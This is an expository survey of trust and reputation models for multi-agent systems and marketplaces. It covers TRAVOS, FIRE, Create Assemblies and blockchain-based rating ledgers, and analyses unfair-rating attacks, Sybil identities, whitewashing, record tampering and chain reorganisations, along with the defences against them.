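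Liars can also avoid the filter by filing very few reports each. *Extensive Experimental Validation of a Personalized Approach for Coping with Unfair Ratings* (Zhang, 2011) gives an example in which four raters each file a single report on a dishonest seller. Three of them lie, the seller scores 0.67, and the lies pass as fair. One report is so little evidence that the rater's range is very wide, from 0.10 to 0.995 for a single good report. The 20 invented reports that lifted a score to 0.72 would also pass if they came from 20 different names.

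An honest majority of raters is least likely when a provider is new. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) point out in *TRAVOS* that if nobody has dealt with the provider yet, the only agents offering an opinion are those with a reason to lie.

### Comparing reports with later experience

An agent that uses TRAVOS starts with its own dealings with the provider. It calculates a beta score from them and checks how much of the beta distribution lies close to that score. If too little does, the agent asks other agents for their counts of good and bad dealings with the provider. There is no shared store of ratings to tamper with, and a rater that alters its own records is giving dishonest feedback.

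Before adding up the counts, the agent estimates how accurate each report is likely to be, because a liar could otherwise outweigh everyone else by claiming thousands of dealings. It divides the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal bands and finds the band that contains the score implied by the report. A report of 20 good dealings and none bad implies a score of 0.95, which is in the top band, 0.8 to 1. The agent then looks up every earlier case in which the same rater gave it a report in that band and the agent went on to deal with the provider concerned. It counts how many of those dealings went well and how many went badly, and draws a beta curve from the two counts. The share of the area under this curve that lies inside the band is the rater's accuracy, ρ.

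Each band has its own record, so a rater cannot make its praise more believable by being right about bad providers.

The agent then shrinks the report towards ignorance, which here means the flat curve it would have with no reports at all. That curve has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation, a measure of width, of 0.289. If the report's own curve has average E and standard deviation σ, the adjusted values are

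E′ = 0.5 + ρ(E − 0.5)

σ′ = 0.289 + ρ(σ − 0.289).

With ρ = 1 the report is unchanged, and with ρ = 0 it has no effect. Finally, the agent converts the adjusted curve back into counts of good and bad dealings and adds them to the other counts. Widening the curve matters as much as moving its average, because it removes the weight a liar gains by claiming many dealings.

Suppose an agent has had 2 good and 8 bad dealings with a provider, and a single rater reports 20 good ones. The table shows how much the report counts under three different records in the top band.

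| Earlier dealings after this rater's top-band reports | ρ | The 20 good dealings count as | Provider's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.9 good, 0.3 bad | 0.30 |
| 2 good, 8 bad | 0.00 | Nothing | 0.25 |
| 10 good | 0.91 | 15.1 good, 0.5 bad | 0.66 |

Without any adjustment, the score would be 0.72. An unknown rater starts with very little influence, so one false report from a stranger barely changes the score, but reports from many strangers can still change it substantially. If 20 new names each reported 20 good dealings, the provider's score would reach 0.58.

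TRAVOS discounts misleading reports without determining why they were wrong. For example, a provider may treat a favoured customer well and everyone else badly, so that the customer's truthful reports mislead other agents. Discounting these reports in the same way as lies is reasonable, since they are no more useful to the agent that asked for them.

### Tests with honest, noisy and lying raters

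Teacy and colleagues tested the model in a simulated market with 101 providers, whose true success rates ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. An agent with no experience of the providers had to estimate each rate from the reports of 20 raters. Honest raters reported their counts unchanged, noisy raters added random errors, and lying raters inverted their results, reporting a provider they had found 90 per cent reliable as 10 per cent reliable. The researchers compared TRAVOS with the filtered beta system and with an agent that guessed 0.5 for every provider. The guessing agent is off by 0.25 on average, while an agent that fully believed a well-informed liar would be off by about 0.5.

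When half of the raters lied, both systems did better than guessing. TRAVOS's error was never larger than the filter's, and it fell as the agent gained experience with the raters. The filter's error stayed the same because it does not learn from the past. When all 20 raters lied, both systems did worse than guessing, though TRAVOS did less badly and improved with experience.

The filter had a small but statistically significant advantage in one case, when all the raters were noisy and the agent had fewer than ten past dealings with each. Their reports were as likely to be too high as too low, so the average report was about right and removing the outliers helped.

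In a further test, the agent combined reports with its own experience of the providers. When half of the raters lied and the agent had ten past dealings based on each rater's advice, it did worse for a time than if it had ignored the reports. With 20 past dealings per rater, this problem disappeared. Even ten per rater is a lot in a large open network, where most raters are strangers.

In *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen compared the systems under tougher conditions. Their simulated market had 90 buyers and six sellers and ran for 60 days. Some buyers left and others joined every day. Two sellers were always honest, two cheated in a quarter of their dealings and two cheated in half. The researchers varied the share of dishonest buyers from 20 to 80 per cent and measured how well each system identified them.

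TRAVOS did better than the filter overall. When half of the buyers were dishonest, the filter was close to random, and in a longer run of 120 days it eventually labeled almost every buyer dishonest, as in the two-liar row of the four-rater example. It also made errors when buyers filed many truthful reports. For example, a seller with 500 good reports and no bad ones scores 0.998, which is above the range of an honest buyer with only one, two or three good reports, so the filter drops that buyer.

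But the filter was much better than TRAVOS in the first ten days when 30 per cent of buyers were dishonest, because it can compare raters with each other before the agent has any experience. Zhang and colleagues describe a slightly different version of TRAVOS, in which an unknown rater starts with an accuracy of 0.5, so this early gap may be a different size for the original.

Their own system relies at first on agreement with other buyers and shifts towards the agent's own experience as that accumulates. It did best overall, although its performance dipped when 40 per cent of buyers were dishonest, because it still gave weight to the public view they had distorted. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) reports that existing models are far less robust to unfair ratings than their designers claimed, and proposes another combination, which discounts raters and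 then filters them. Discounting first presumably gives the filter a better chance of finding an honest majority.

### Accurate until a lie pays

TRAVOS predicts a rater's next report from its previous ones, so a rater can exploit it by reporting accurately for a while and then lying. In the table of rater records, a false report from a rater with ten accurate ones raised a bad provider's score from 0.25 to 0.66. An agent that requires a score of at least 0.6 would then deal with that provider.

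The agent discovers the lie when the dealing goes wrong, but the rater's accuracy falls slowly. It drops from 0.91 to 0.73 after the first exposed lie, to 0.50 after the second and to 0.30 after the third. It falls below a stranger's 0.20 only after the fourth, when it reaches 0.16. The rater can then return to 0.20 by taking a new name.

An agent that has just joined has no record for any rater, so it discounts honest and dishonest reports equally when it most needs advice. Pooling records with other agents would help, but those agents might lie about the raters.

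TRAVOS can also blame honest raters when a provider changes its behaviour. If a rater truthfully reports that a provider is good and the provider then starts to cheat, the agent has a bad dealing and blames the rater. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, when sellers were honest at first and then switched to cheating once, TRAVOS identified dishonest buyers little better than chance. Teacy and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes constant behaviour. Jøsang and Ismail had already suggested a partial remedy, a *forgetting factor* between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of all older feedback each time a new report arrives. With a factor of 0.9, a report has about a third of its original weight after ten more have arrived. However, forgetting also reduces the weight of old lies, so it helps a liar who then reports honestly for a while.

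### Which lies do the most damage

The dishonest raters in the TRAVOS experiments always reported the opposite of the truth. An agent that recognises this pattern can invert each report and learn as much as it would from an honest rater. TRAVOS only reduces the influence of such reports, so it loses this information.

Wang, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Using Information Theory to Improve the Robustness of Trust Systems*, looked for the lies that leave an agent with the least to learn. They measure what a report reveals about the rater's true experience by how much it reduces the agent's uncertainty. In symbols, this is

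H(O) − H(O|R),

where O is what the rater observed, R is what it reports, and H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Suppose a rater has had three dealings with a provider, of which 0, 1, 2 or 3 were good. The agent considers all four counts equally likely, so an honest report gives the agent 2 bits of information. The table compares two ways of lying, assuming that the agent knows how many raters are honest and how the others lie. Liars in the middle column reverse their counts, reporting 3 for 0 and 2 for 1. Liars in the right-hand column pick one of the three false counts at random.

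| Honest raters | Bits per report if liars reverse the truth | Bits per report if liars pick a false count at random |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 25% | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0% | 2.00 | 0.42 |

Random lies do far more damage. If a quarter of raters are honest, each of the four possible reports is equally likely whatever the rater saw, so the agent learns nothing. If a rater has had n dealings, reports can become worthless only when the share of honest raters is 1/(n + 1) or less, which is about 9 per cent for ten dealings. The agent therefore does not need an honest majority, but to manage without one it must know a great deal about the liars.

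In the last row, where nobody is honest, reports become slightly informative again because a rater who never tells the truth rules out one possibility with every report. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a card game with one ace, one king and one queen. Alice holds the king and asks Bob what he has. If she knows that Bob always lies and he says "queen", she can tell that he has the ace. To reveal nothing, a dishonest rater has to tell the truth some of the time. In the three-dealing example, this is a quarter of the time when no other rater is honest.

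Random lying best hides the rater's own experience, but another strategy can sometimes better hide the provider's true success rate. In an example with two dealings and two-thirds of raters honest, random lies revealed 0.219 bits about the success rate, while a strategy that Wang and colleagues found by computer search revealed 0.193. Under that strategy, a liar who had seen no good dealings claimed two 71 per cent of the time and one 29 per cent. Larger lies were more harmful in this example because a count that is wrong by one still gives a rough idea of the provider.

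The researchers then gave TRAVOS and two other trust models, BLADE and MET, the correct probability that each rater was honest, and exposed them to these worst-case lies. All three made overconfident predictions. TRAVOS at first became less accurate as the share of honest raters rose, because it gave the reports too much weight. A calculation that assumed the worst-case strategy did better, both against that strategy and against a range of others. To interpret a rater's reports, an agent therefore needs some idea of how the rater lies as well as how often.

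*Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2016) applies the same measure to raters who give a series of good-or-bad ratings. Dishonest raters can change their behaviour during the series. In a *camouflage attack*, they rate honestly for a while and lie from then on.

The damage dishonest raters do depends on whether the agent can check old ratings. If it never can, a liar gains nothing from a good record. If half of the raters are then honest, the others can make every rating worthless by always lying, and any honest rating they give as camouflage doesn't help them but gives the agent one bit of information.

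If the agent can always check ratings, camouflage is still far from the worst attack. Ten ratings from honest raters give the agent 10 bits of information. If half of the raters are honest and the rest use camouflage, ten ratings still give it 9 bits, no matter when the dishonest raters start lying. This is because once the agent catches the first lie, it knows how to read all later ratings. The most damaging strategy is close to tossing a coin before each rating to decide whether to lie, while making sure to lie at least once. The agent then gets about 4 bits. Dishonest raters would have to outnumber honest ones by more than a thousand to one to make all ten ratings worthless.

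These results weaken the objection about patient liars but don't remove it. They measure what an ideal agent could learn if it knew the attackers' strategy, and TRAVOS is not such an agent. They also weight every rating equally. A rater that tells the truth about nine small purchases and lies about one large one provides plenty of information, but the victim may lose more on the large purchase than it gained from the other nine.

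The same approach casts doubt on dropping raters at all. Muller, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *How to Use Information Theory to Mitigate Unfair Rating Attacks*, find that blocking suspicious raters can only make a system less robust, unless the system can use only a limited number of ratings. In that case, it should prefer the less suspicious ones. Observing actual transactions makes the system more robust. Even a doubtful report has some value to an agent that can interpret it correctly. The 2004 filter and TRAVOS both give up some of this value for a simpler rule that needs no theory of how each rater lies.

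The 2015 analysis treats liars as independent. A follow-up by Wang, Muller and colleagues, *Quantifying Robustness of Trust Systems against Collusive Unfair Rating Attacks*, extends the measure to raters who coordinate and identifies their strongest attacks. The 20 invented reports that raised a score from 0.25 to 0.72 are closer to this case, since one provider would normally arrange all of them.

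## Certified reputation and Create Assemblies: records kept by the agent they describe

An agent that uses TRAVOS has to find others that have dealt with a provider and ask each of them for its counts. The search takes time and may find nobody. The provider knows all its past customers and is always there when a new one is deciding, so it could keep the record itself, but it also has the most to gain from falsifying it.

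In both *certified reputation* and *Create Assemblies*, the provider keeps the record about itself. In certified reputation, the provider shows the record to strangers to win their business, while in Create Assemblies, the provider consults it privately to decide whether it is good enough to take a job.

### References for a stranger

Certified reputation is one of four parts of FIRE, a trust model that Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, designed for systems that agents can join and leave at will. The other parts use the agent's own past dealings, reports from witnesses it has tracked down, and rules about roles, such as trusting agents with the same owner. The certified part works like references in a job application:

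1. After each dealing, the provider asks its customer for a signed rating between −1 and +1.
2. The provider chooses which ratings to keep.
3. A stranger who is considering the provider asks for references, and the provider sends them.
4. The stranger averages the ratings, giving recent ones more weight.

Only the stranger and the provider take part in the last two steps, which makes the method fast. Huynh and colleagues tested it in a simulated market with 100 providers, half of them harmful, where each transaction was worth between −10 and +10 to the customer. Customers who used their own experience and witnesses lost an average of 0.50 in their first transaction and gained 2.57 in their tenth. Those who also used certified references gained 0.71 in their first and 5.89 in their tenth. When customers combined their own experience with certified references instead of witnesses, the simulation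 ran about 15 times faster.

Customers give up some privacy, because the provider learns exactly how each of them rated it. The provider may retaliate against a customer for a bad reference, or treat that customer better next time to get a good one. Huynh and colleagues leave these reactions to future work.

### Leaving out the bad ones

The signature prevents forgery, but it doesn't stop the provider from withholding references. In the example at the start, P tampered with storage when it deleted bad reports from a computer it controlled. Here, step 2 of the protocol allows the provider to leave out bad references. A provider with 20 good and 10 bad references has a beta score of 21/32, or 0.66. If it hides the bad ones, its score is 21/22, or 0.95.

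FIRE uses a different formula, which rewards hiding twice. Besides the average rating, it calculates how reliable that average is, partly from how much the ratings disagree:

1 − ½ × (average distance of the ratings from their mean).

If a provider has 20 recent ratings of +1 and 10 of −1, the mean is 0.33 and the reliability is 0.56. If it presents only the good ratings, both rise to 1. The formula uses agreement among references as a sign of quality, but a provider that picks its own references can always choose ones that agree.

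Huynh and colleagues expect providers to show only their best ratings, so they give certified references a weight of 0.5, the lowest of the four sources. Witnesses have a weight of 1 and the agent's own experience has a weight of 2. The low weight on references protects an agent that has already dealt with the provider. After a single recent dealing that it rated −1, its combined trust in the provider is −0.33, however many perfect references the provider shows.

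Weighting doesn't protect a stranger with no other information. The weighted average of a single number is that number, whatever its weight, so the stranger's trust in the provider is a perfect 1. FIRE gives this result a reliability of only 0.09, but the simulated customers ignored reliability when they compared providers. Apart from occasional random choices, they chose the provider with the highest trust.

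Hiding bad ratings would probably have done little harm in that simulation, because customers gave honest ratings on a fine scale. Even the best ratings of a bad provider were usually poor, so a good provider would still have looked better. With good-or-bad ratings, a provider that succeeded 20 times out of 30 can hide its 10 failures and show the same references as one that succeeded 20 times out of 20.

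Huynh's thesis, *Trust and reputation in open multi-agent systems* (2006), adds a credibility measure to FIRE to deal with inaccurate reports from witnesses and referees. The measure can reduce the influence of a referee who lies, but in this case every reference the agent presents is true.

### Making a gap visible

To expose a missing reference, the two sides need to record the transaction before they know its outcome. The provider can sign a receipt with a *sequence number* at the start, and the customer adds a signed rating at the end. If the provider then shows a stranger references numbered 1 to 30 with ten numbers missing, the stranger knows something is wrong.

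P could fill the gaps by asking accomplices to sign good references under the missing numbers. A *hash chain* prevents this. Each new record includes a hash, a short fingerprint of the previous record that changes if anything in that record changes. If P replaces a bad record 13, the fingerprint in record 14 no longer matches. P can't correct record 14 without a new signature from the customer who signed it, and a corrected record 14 would no longer match the fingerprint in record 15.

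P can get around both safeguards by discarding a bad record before its next dealing. When dealing 13 goes wrong, P throws the record away and gives the number 13 to the next customer. If P does this after every failure, it ends up with 20 good references, numbered 1 to 20 and correctly chained.

Only the cheated customers still have evidence. If each kept a copy of its receipt, anyone who compares the copies with P's chain will find two different dealings with the same number, both signed by P. But the stranger first has to find those customers, which brings back the search for witnesses that certified reputation was meant to avoid. Customers could instead post their receipts in a shared place. Huynh and colleagues mention an earlier protocol, RCertPX, that also stores ratings with the rated agent and lets readers verify them with the raters. Contacting the raters named in P's references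 would not help, because P has left out the ones who would complain.

The table shows which tricks each set of safeguards exposes, assuming in the last column that the stranger can find the copies.

| What the provider does | Sequence numbers | Numbers and hash chain | Numbers, chain and customers' copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out an old bad reference | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Replaces an old bad reference with a false good one | Not exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
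| Discards a bad reference immediately and reuses its number | Not exposed | Not exposed | Exposed |
| Agrees with the customer on a false rating, or on keeping no record | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |

In the last row, both sides collude, so their copies agree or don't exist. Accomplices can add as many good references as they like without leaving a gap in the numbering. P can also abandon the chain and start again at number 1 under a new name.

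A gap doesn't prove that the provider cheated, either. Some customers don't file ratings, and a hostile one could withhold a rating to make an honest provider look evasive. The provider can respond by showing the unrated receipt. But a dishonest provider can hide a bad rating by showing the receipt and claiming that the rating never arrived, unless the customer produces a copy.

### A provider that judges itself

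In Create Assemblies, nobody but the provider needs to see the record. Lygizou and Kalles named the model after groups of neurons, called assemblies, that form in the brain as the connections between them strengthen. The version in *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* works as follows:

1. **Request.** An agent that needs a service, the requester, broadcasts the task and the quality it wants to all nearby providers.
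2. **First estimate.** Each provider keeps a separate weight, *w*, between 0 and 1, for each requester and task. It represents the provider's chance of doing that task successfully. For a new requester, it starts at the average of the provider's weights for the same task with others, or at 0.5 if there are none.
3. **Decision.** The provider takes the job if it is still open and *w* is at least 0.5.
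4. **Feedback.** The requester rates the result.
5. **Update.** The provider changes the weight to

w + 0.1(1 − w) after a success,

w − 0.1(1 − w) after a failure.

The weight never goes below 0. A provider that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.55 after a success and to 0.45 after a failure. A new provider that fails its first attempt will turn down that task from everyone else as well, because each new weight starts at the average of 0.45.

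Experienced providers learn much more slowly because the penalty for failure shrinks as the weight approaches 1. When the weight is 0.95, a failure lowers it by only 0.005. By these formulas, a provider that has succeeded 20 times with one requester would have to fail 23 times in a row before it stopped serving that requester.

The 2025 version adds a faster check. Requesters can ask for one of five levels of quality, and a provider's performance ranges from −10 to +10. If its latest performance was zero or below, the provider classifies itself as bad. It then lowers its weight to 0.45 whenever it receives a request for one of the three highest levels, and so turns the job down.

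A provider can take its record along when it joins another system. *A biologically inspired computational trust model for open multi-agent systems* (2024), an earlier paper by Lygizou and Kalles, presents this as a key advantage. Carrying the record over is safe as long as only the provider relies on it. If requesters in the new system accepted it as evidence, the provider could leave out its failures, as it can in certified reputation.

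### False ratings, floods and altered records

Lygizou and Kalles go through the common attacks on trust models one by one. Their strongest point is that agents never share opinions about each other, so no third party can send a false recommendation. Providers don't recommend themselves either. A ring of colluders like those in EigenTrust therefore couldn't mislead other agents by recommending each other.

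The requester can still give a false rating. If it is too high, the provider overestimates its ability and takes jobs it can't do. Lygizou and Kalles suggest comparing each rating with the average or median of the provider's other weights, or making requesters who overrate a service pay more for it. Like the majority filter from 2004, the comparison works only if most ratings are honest.

Lygizou and Kalles consider the model resilient to ratings that are too low, because the provider lowers its weight for the lying requester and becomes less likely to serve it again. But if a good provider's first customer falsely reports a failure, the weight drops to 0.45, and the provider turns down that task from every new requester.

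In the older version, a provider's experience gives it some protection against false reports. If it has ten weights of 0.7 for a task, one false report from an unknown requester only lowers the average to 0.697. The faster check removes this protection. If the provider takes its performance figure from the requester's rating, as the description of the feedback step implies, a single false rating of zero or below makes it classify itself as bad, however long its record, and refuse high-quality work for all requesters.

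To recover, the victim has to do well on a job at one of the two lowest levels. Requesters ask for jobs at those levels only after nobody has accepted one at a higher level, so the victim may wait a long time if capable competitors are nearby. The attacker can also repeat the false report under a new name. One false report may be enough to ruin a good score here, whereas bad-mouthing in the earlier examples needed many.

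Lygizou and Kalles recognise that a Sybil attacker could use many false requesters to confuse a provider about its own ability and exhaust its resources, but they leave defences against floods to future research. Broadcasting requests lets another provider take the job if one is down, but it also sends each false request to every provider nearby. In the published algorithm, a provider deletes a request after dealing with it but keeps the weight it created. If a thousand false requesters each asked for all five quality levels, every provider nearby would be left with 5,000 useless weights in memory.

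An intruder could also alter the weights directly. Lowering them below 0.5 would make a good provider refuse work, while raising them would make a bad one accept jobs it can't do. Lygizou and Kalles suggest a blockchain to prevent this. A blockchain would not stop false ratings, and it would require more storage and communication in a model meant for small devices.

### Whitewashing when nobody chooses

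Lygizou and Kalles argue that whitewashing does not work against Create Assemblies. Requesters don't choose providers, so a provider gains nothing by taking a new name to get a clean record. Lygizou and Kalles make the same argument about *on-off attacks*, in which a provider behaves well to build up a reputation and then exploits it.

Both statements are true, but they don't make requesters any safer. In other systems, cheats change names or behave well for a while because they lose business if they have a bad record. In Create Assemblies, a dishonest provider loses nothing by having one. It can ignore its own weights, accept every request and cheat every time under the same name. EigenTrust's attackers at least had to supply some good files before they could do much damage.

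The rules of the simulated market make this even easier. A requester first asks for perfect service and lowers its demands only if nobody accepts within a set time. Few honest providers can deliver perfect service, so most of them learn to wait for a later request. A dishonest provider can accept immediately and get the job before the honest ones respond. In the model, the requester cannot refuse that provider next time.

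Lygizou and Kalles acknowledge that a provider could knowingly take a job it will do badly, and propose fines, contracts or credits that dishonest providers would lose. They have not added any of these to the model. Fines would also give dishonest providers a reason to change names again, unless new names were expensive or required a deposit.

Another solution is to let the requester choose the provider again. In ConTrust, a 2022 model that Lygizou and Kalles discuss, providers also judge their own ability and volunteer, but the requester assesses the volunteers and picks one. Providers in such a system benefit from a good reputation again, so they can again gain from whitewashing and on-off behaviour.

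The argument also covers only providers, but a requester can whitewash too. Suppose a provider has learned to avoid a requester that gives false ratings and now assigns it a weight of 0.45. If the requester returns under a new name, the provider starts it at its average weight for other requesters, perhaps 0.7, and serves it again.

### Simulations with honest agents

Lygizou and Kalles compared the 2025 version with FIRE in fourteen simulations, using the same kind of market that Huynh and colleagues used. Of the 100 providers, 10 were good, 40 ordinary, 45 bad and 5 unpredictable. Each trust model had 500 requesters, and the simulations ran for 500 rounds.

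| Conditions | Which model gave requesters more |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Create Assemblies, except in the first dealing |
| Providers' performance drifts | Create Assemblies in most early dealings, FIRE slightly later on |
| Providers switch abruptly between types | Create Assemblies, except in the first dealing |
| Up to 10% of providers replaced each round | Create Assemblies |
| Up to 30% of providers replaced each round | FIRE |
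| Up to 10% of requesters replaced each round | Create Assemblies |
| Several kinds of change at once | Create Assemblies |

FIRE did better when many providers were new, because a new provider in Create Assemblies has to discover its own limits by failing. Replacing requesters hurts FIRE more, because it loses them as witnesses. *Using Deep Q-Learning to Dynamically Toggle between Push/Pull Actions* (Lygizou and Kalles, 2024) tries combining the two models by having requesters learn when to broadcast a task and when to choose a provider themselves.

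All fourteen simulations assumed that agents were honest and followed the protocol, so none included a false rating, a flood of requests or an altered record. The claims of resilience to attacks are therefore untested arguments, and Lygizou and Kalles write that resilience to insiders needs deeper analysis.

The assumption also favours Create Assemblies in the comparison. Huynh and colleagues assumed honest ratings too, but FIRE can work without honest providers, because requesters can learn to avoid a bad one whatever its motives. Create Assemblies depends on bad providers recognising their own failings and withdrawing, which they always did in these simulations.

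A later study, *From Coordination to Personalization* (Lygizou and Kalles, 2025), comes closer to testing inaccurate ratings. It simulates a hospital emergency department in which doctors ask for a drip to be inserted and nurses decide whether to take the task. The framework allows for doctors who consistently overestimate or underestimate how demanding a task is. A nurse succeeds if she finishes within the time the doctor expected, so a doctor's bias can cause good work to be recorded as a failure or poor work as a success.

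With Create Assemblies, nurses significantly favoured some doctors over others in 18 of 60 runs, when chance alone would produce about three. This never happened when nurses took requests in order of arrival. Biased ratings are one possible explanation, since nurses would come to avoid doctors who rated them harshly. Lygizou and Kalles had described this avoidance as a defence against unfair requesters, but in a hospital the doctor's patients have to wait.

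Create Assemblies reduced the harm done by weak nurses, but patients waited longer than under the first-come rule because nurses refused difficult tasks. When the researchers added a strong nurse to take the jobs that a weak one had declined, the number of patients served per shift rose from about 22 to 42. An attacker who used false ratings to make good nurses doubt themselves could presumably cause similar delays, but the experiments included no malicious agents.

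## An Internet of Things marketplace: keeping ratings on a blockchain

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment, vote and earn a reputation score called karma. In early 2026, anyone on the internet could read and change the database that held all of this. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how the company found the flaw within minutes while browsing the site as an ordinary visitor.

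Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a hosted database service that gives each site a key that visitors' browsers can see. This is safe as long as the site also sets rules about which records each visitor may read or change, but Moltbook had set none. The key exposed about 4.75 million records, including private messages and the login tokens of 1.5 million registered agents. One record listed an agent called KingMolt, with its token and karma of 502,223.

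Outsiders could also write to the database. Wiz showed this by replacing the title and text of a live post, and could still do so after Moltbook's first fixes. Moltbook closed the last gaps on 1 February, about three hours after Wiz first contacted it. Wiz does not report any tampering with votes or karma, but it questions whether either was reliable while the database was open.

An attacker could have raised its karma by writing a new number into the database, which is storage tampering. It could also have used stolen tokens to vote as other agents, and the database would have recorded those votes as genuine. Attackers did not even need to steal tokens, because anyone could register millions of agents with a simple script. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each.

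A blockchain protects mainly against the first of these attacks. Participants sign their entries, and the network gathers them into blocks. The blocks form a hash chain like the one a provider could keep for its own references, but many computers hold copies, so a provider can't quietly discard a bad entry. The computers also need a rule for choosing between conflicting copies. On many blockchains, *miners* compete to add the next block by solving a computational puzzle, and the computers accept the chain that took the most computation to build.

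### Buying a sensor reading

Moeinzadeh Mirhosseini, Fanian and Gulliver (2021), in *A Trust and Reputation System for IoT Exploiting Distributed Ledger Technology*, propose a marketplace where connected devices sell each other data, such as sensor readings. Earlier reputation systems kept payments and ratings apart. This one puts both on the same ledger, and a trade works as follows:

1. **Joining.** The seller publishes a message that describes its service and points to a file with more details. It has no reputation at first, unless it obtains some by solving a puzzle and *burning* coins, which makes them permanently unspendable.
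2. **Request.** The buyer asks for a trade and can suggest mediators in case of a dispute.
3. **Approval.** The seller can check the buyer's history and refuse. If it accepts, it replies with the mediators it prefers, and the buyer picks one. The seller can also set a "NoFeedback" flag, which takes the trade out of the rating system.
4. **Payment.** The buyer's money is locked until the buyer releases it. If either side complains, the mediator takes over and decides.
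5. **Rating.** The buyer files a review of the trade.

The ledger holds the payments, the reviews and the seller's first message. Each device can use any formula to calculate scores from the reviews, or pay another device to calculate them, so there is no official score for an attacker to change.

Most entries go into a *Tangle*, the type of ledger that the IOTA network uses, which has no miners. To add a transaction, a device must solve a puzzle and check two earlier transactions. The puzzles make the record hard to rewrite, so a Tangle is weaker at times of day when devices add few transactions. Moeinzadeh Mirhosseini and colleagues therefore add a blockchain whose miners earn coins for filling the Tangle with dummy transactions.

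Many sensors are too weak to solve the puzzles. They can instead broadcast a request with the number of messages they want to send and the total fee they will pay, and a miner then solves the puzzles for them. Sensors must also burn some coins with each request, because an attacker that is also a miner could pay the fee to itself but could not recover the burned coins.

The table shows what the main attacks cost under these rules.

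| Attack | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|
| Rate a seller without trading | Impossible, because each review needs an approved and paid trade |
| Bad-mouth an honest seller | The price of one purchase per rating, if the seller accepts the buyer |
| Praise an accomplice | Transaction costs only, because the accomplice can return the price |
| Come back under a new name | A puzzle and burned coins, or a start with no reputation |
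| Flood the network with requests | A puzzle for each message, or burned coins and a fee |
| Change an old rating | More than half of the computing power behind the ledger |

Bad-mouthing becomes much more expensive than ballot stuffing. In the earlier example, five false bad reports made an honest provider lose its customers. If a reading costs 10 coins, the attacker now has to pay the victim 50 coins to file those reports. The bad provider P needed 36 false good reports, which require 360 coins in payments. But P can return the same 10 coins after every trade, so its accomplices never need more than 10 coins plus transaction costs.

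Sellers can refuse buyers so that known slanderers can't rate them. A bad seller can use the same right to turn away anyone who has written honest negative reviews. The NoFeedback flag helps a dishonest seller even more, because the seller can accept ratings from accomplices and set the flag for everyone else. The buyer sees the flag before it pays and can decline to buy, but a device that urgently needs a reading may have no alternative.

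Moeinzadeh Mirhosseini and colleagues tested the design on one computer, emulating about 300 honest nodes and 200 malicious ones controlled by a single attacker. They had 100 honest nodes classify other nodes as trustworthy or not. These classifications were more accurate than those made with TrustChain, an earlier system in which each node stores its own transactions. But the researchers combined all the attacks into one measure of accuracy, so it's hard to tell how well the design withstands colluding nodes.

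### A receipt for every rating

In *A Blockchain-Based Trust Management Framework with Verifiable Interactions*, Pal, Hill and colleagues (2021) tie each rating to a specific interaction. Their example is a market for printing services. When a customer uses a printer, a *smart contract* (a program that runs on the blockchain) records the customer's address, the printer's address and a unique number as proof of interaction.

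The customer submits a rating with the same number. A second smart contract rejects the rating unless the deal is on record and the rating comes from the account that took part in it. A customer can rate the same job several times, but only one rating counts towards the score. Unlike the sensor marketplace, this protocol has no flag that lets the provider switch ratings off.

Competing services, called trust providers, calculate the scores. They can use different formulas, but they all work from the same public ratings, so a customer who suspects a false score can ask another service or repeat the calculation.

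The smart contract can't verify whether the printer printed anything. It relies on the trust providers' list of valid dealings, so a dishonest trust provider could add a dealing that never happened. Others could check the list against the usage records on the blockchain, if those records are genuine. Pal and colleagues did not test this check. Their prototype had three nodes and one trust provider, and they assumed that every rating was valid to measure the maximum speed.

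They acknowledge that colluders can refund each other, but point out that arranging refunds complicates an attack. They expect trust providers to spot colluders from the pattern of their ratings. Suspicious patterns include a sudden burst of ratings, a group of accounts that have all rated only one provider, and a customer who keeps returning to a provider and rating it badly.

Pal and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to keep many false accounts active for long. That may be true if people run the accounts by hand, but software can run hundreds of them for months. To look normal, the accounts could also rate other providers, which would cost the attacker very little money unless those providers were honest.

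A blockchain preserves false ratings as reliably as true ones. Putra and colleagues conclude in their review that blockchain alone cannot establish whether the data on it is trustworthy. Moeinzadeh Mirhosseini and colleagues rely on the scoring formula to resist Sybil attacks, and suggest one that gives no credit to fake identities, such as a Markov chain, the method behind EigenTrust. A marketplace using that method could face the same spies as EigenTrust. A spy would sell accurate readings to honest buyers and give a cheat high ratings, with a valid receipt for every rating.

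### Rewriting recent blocks

The argument that nobody can alter old ratings assumes that no attacker controls the process for agreeing on new blocks. Suppose an attacker wants to remove a rating and starts *z* blocks behind the honest miners. If it has a share *q* of the computing power, and *q* is less than half, its chance of ever catching up is

(q/(1 − q))ᶻ.

| Attacker's share of computing power | 6 blocks behind | 18 blocks behind |
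|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.6% | 0.00002% |
| 40% | 8.8% | 0.07% |
| 45% | 30% | 2.7% |
| 50% or more | Certain | Certain |

Old ratings are therefore much safer than recent ones, which an attacker with a large minority has a real chance of removing.

On 14 September 2025, this kind of *reorganisation* happened to Monero, a cryptocurrency. A mining pool called Qubic secretly built a chain longer than the public one, then released it. The other computers switched to it, as their rules required, and discarded 18 blocks. ForkLog's *Monero Experiences Largest Block Reorganisation in 12 Years* reported 117 invalidated transactions, and a later count found 115.

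Qubic advertised its campaign as a "51% takeover", but Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, estimate that it produced 23 per cent of blocks on average. Its share passed half in some hours but never reached 51 per cent over a whole day. The table's small percentages are less reassuring against an attacker like this, which starts level with the honest miners and can try repeatedly.

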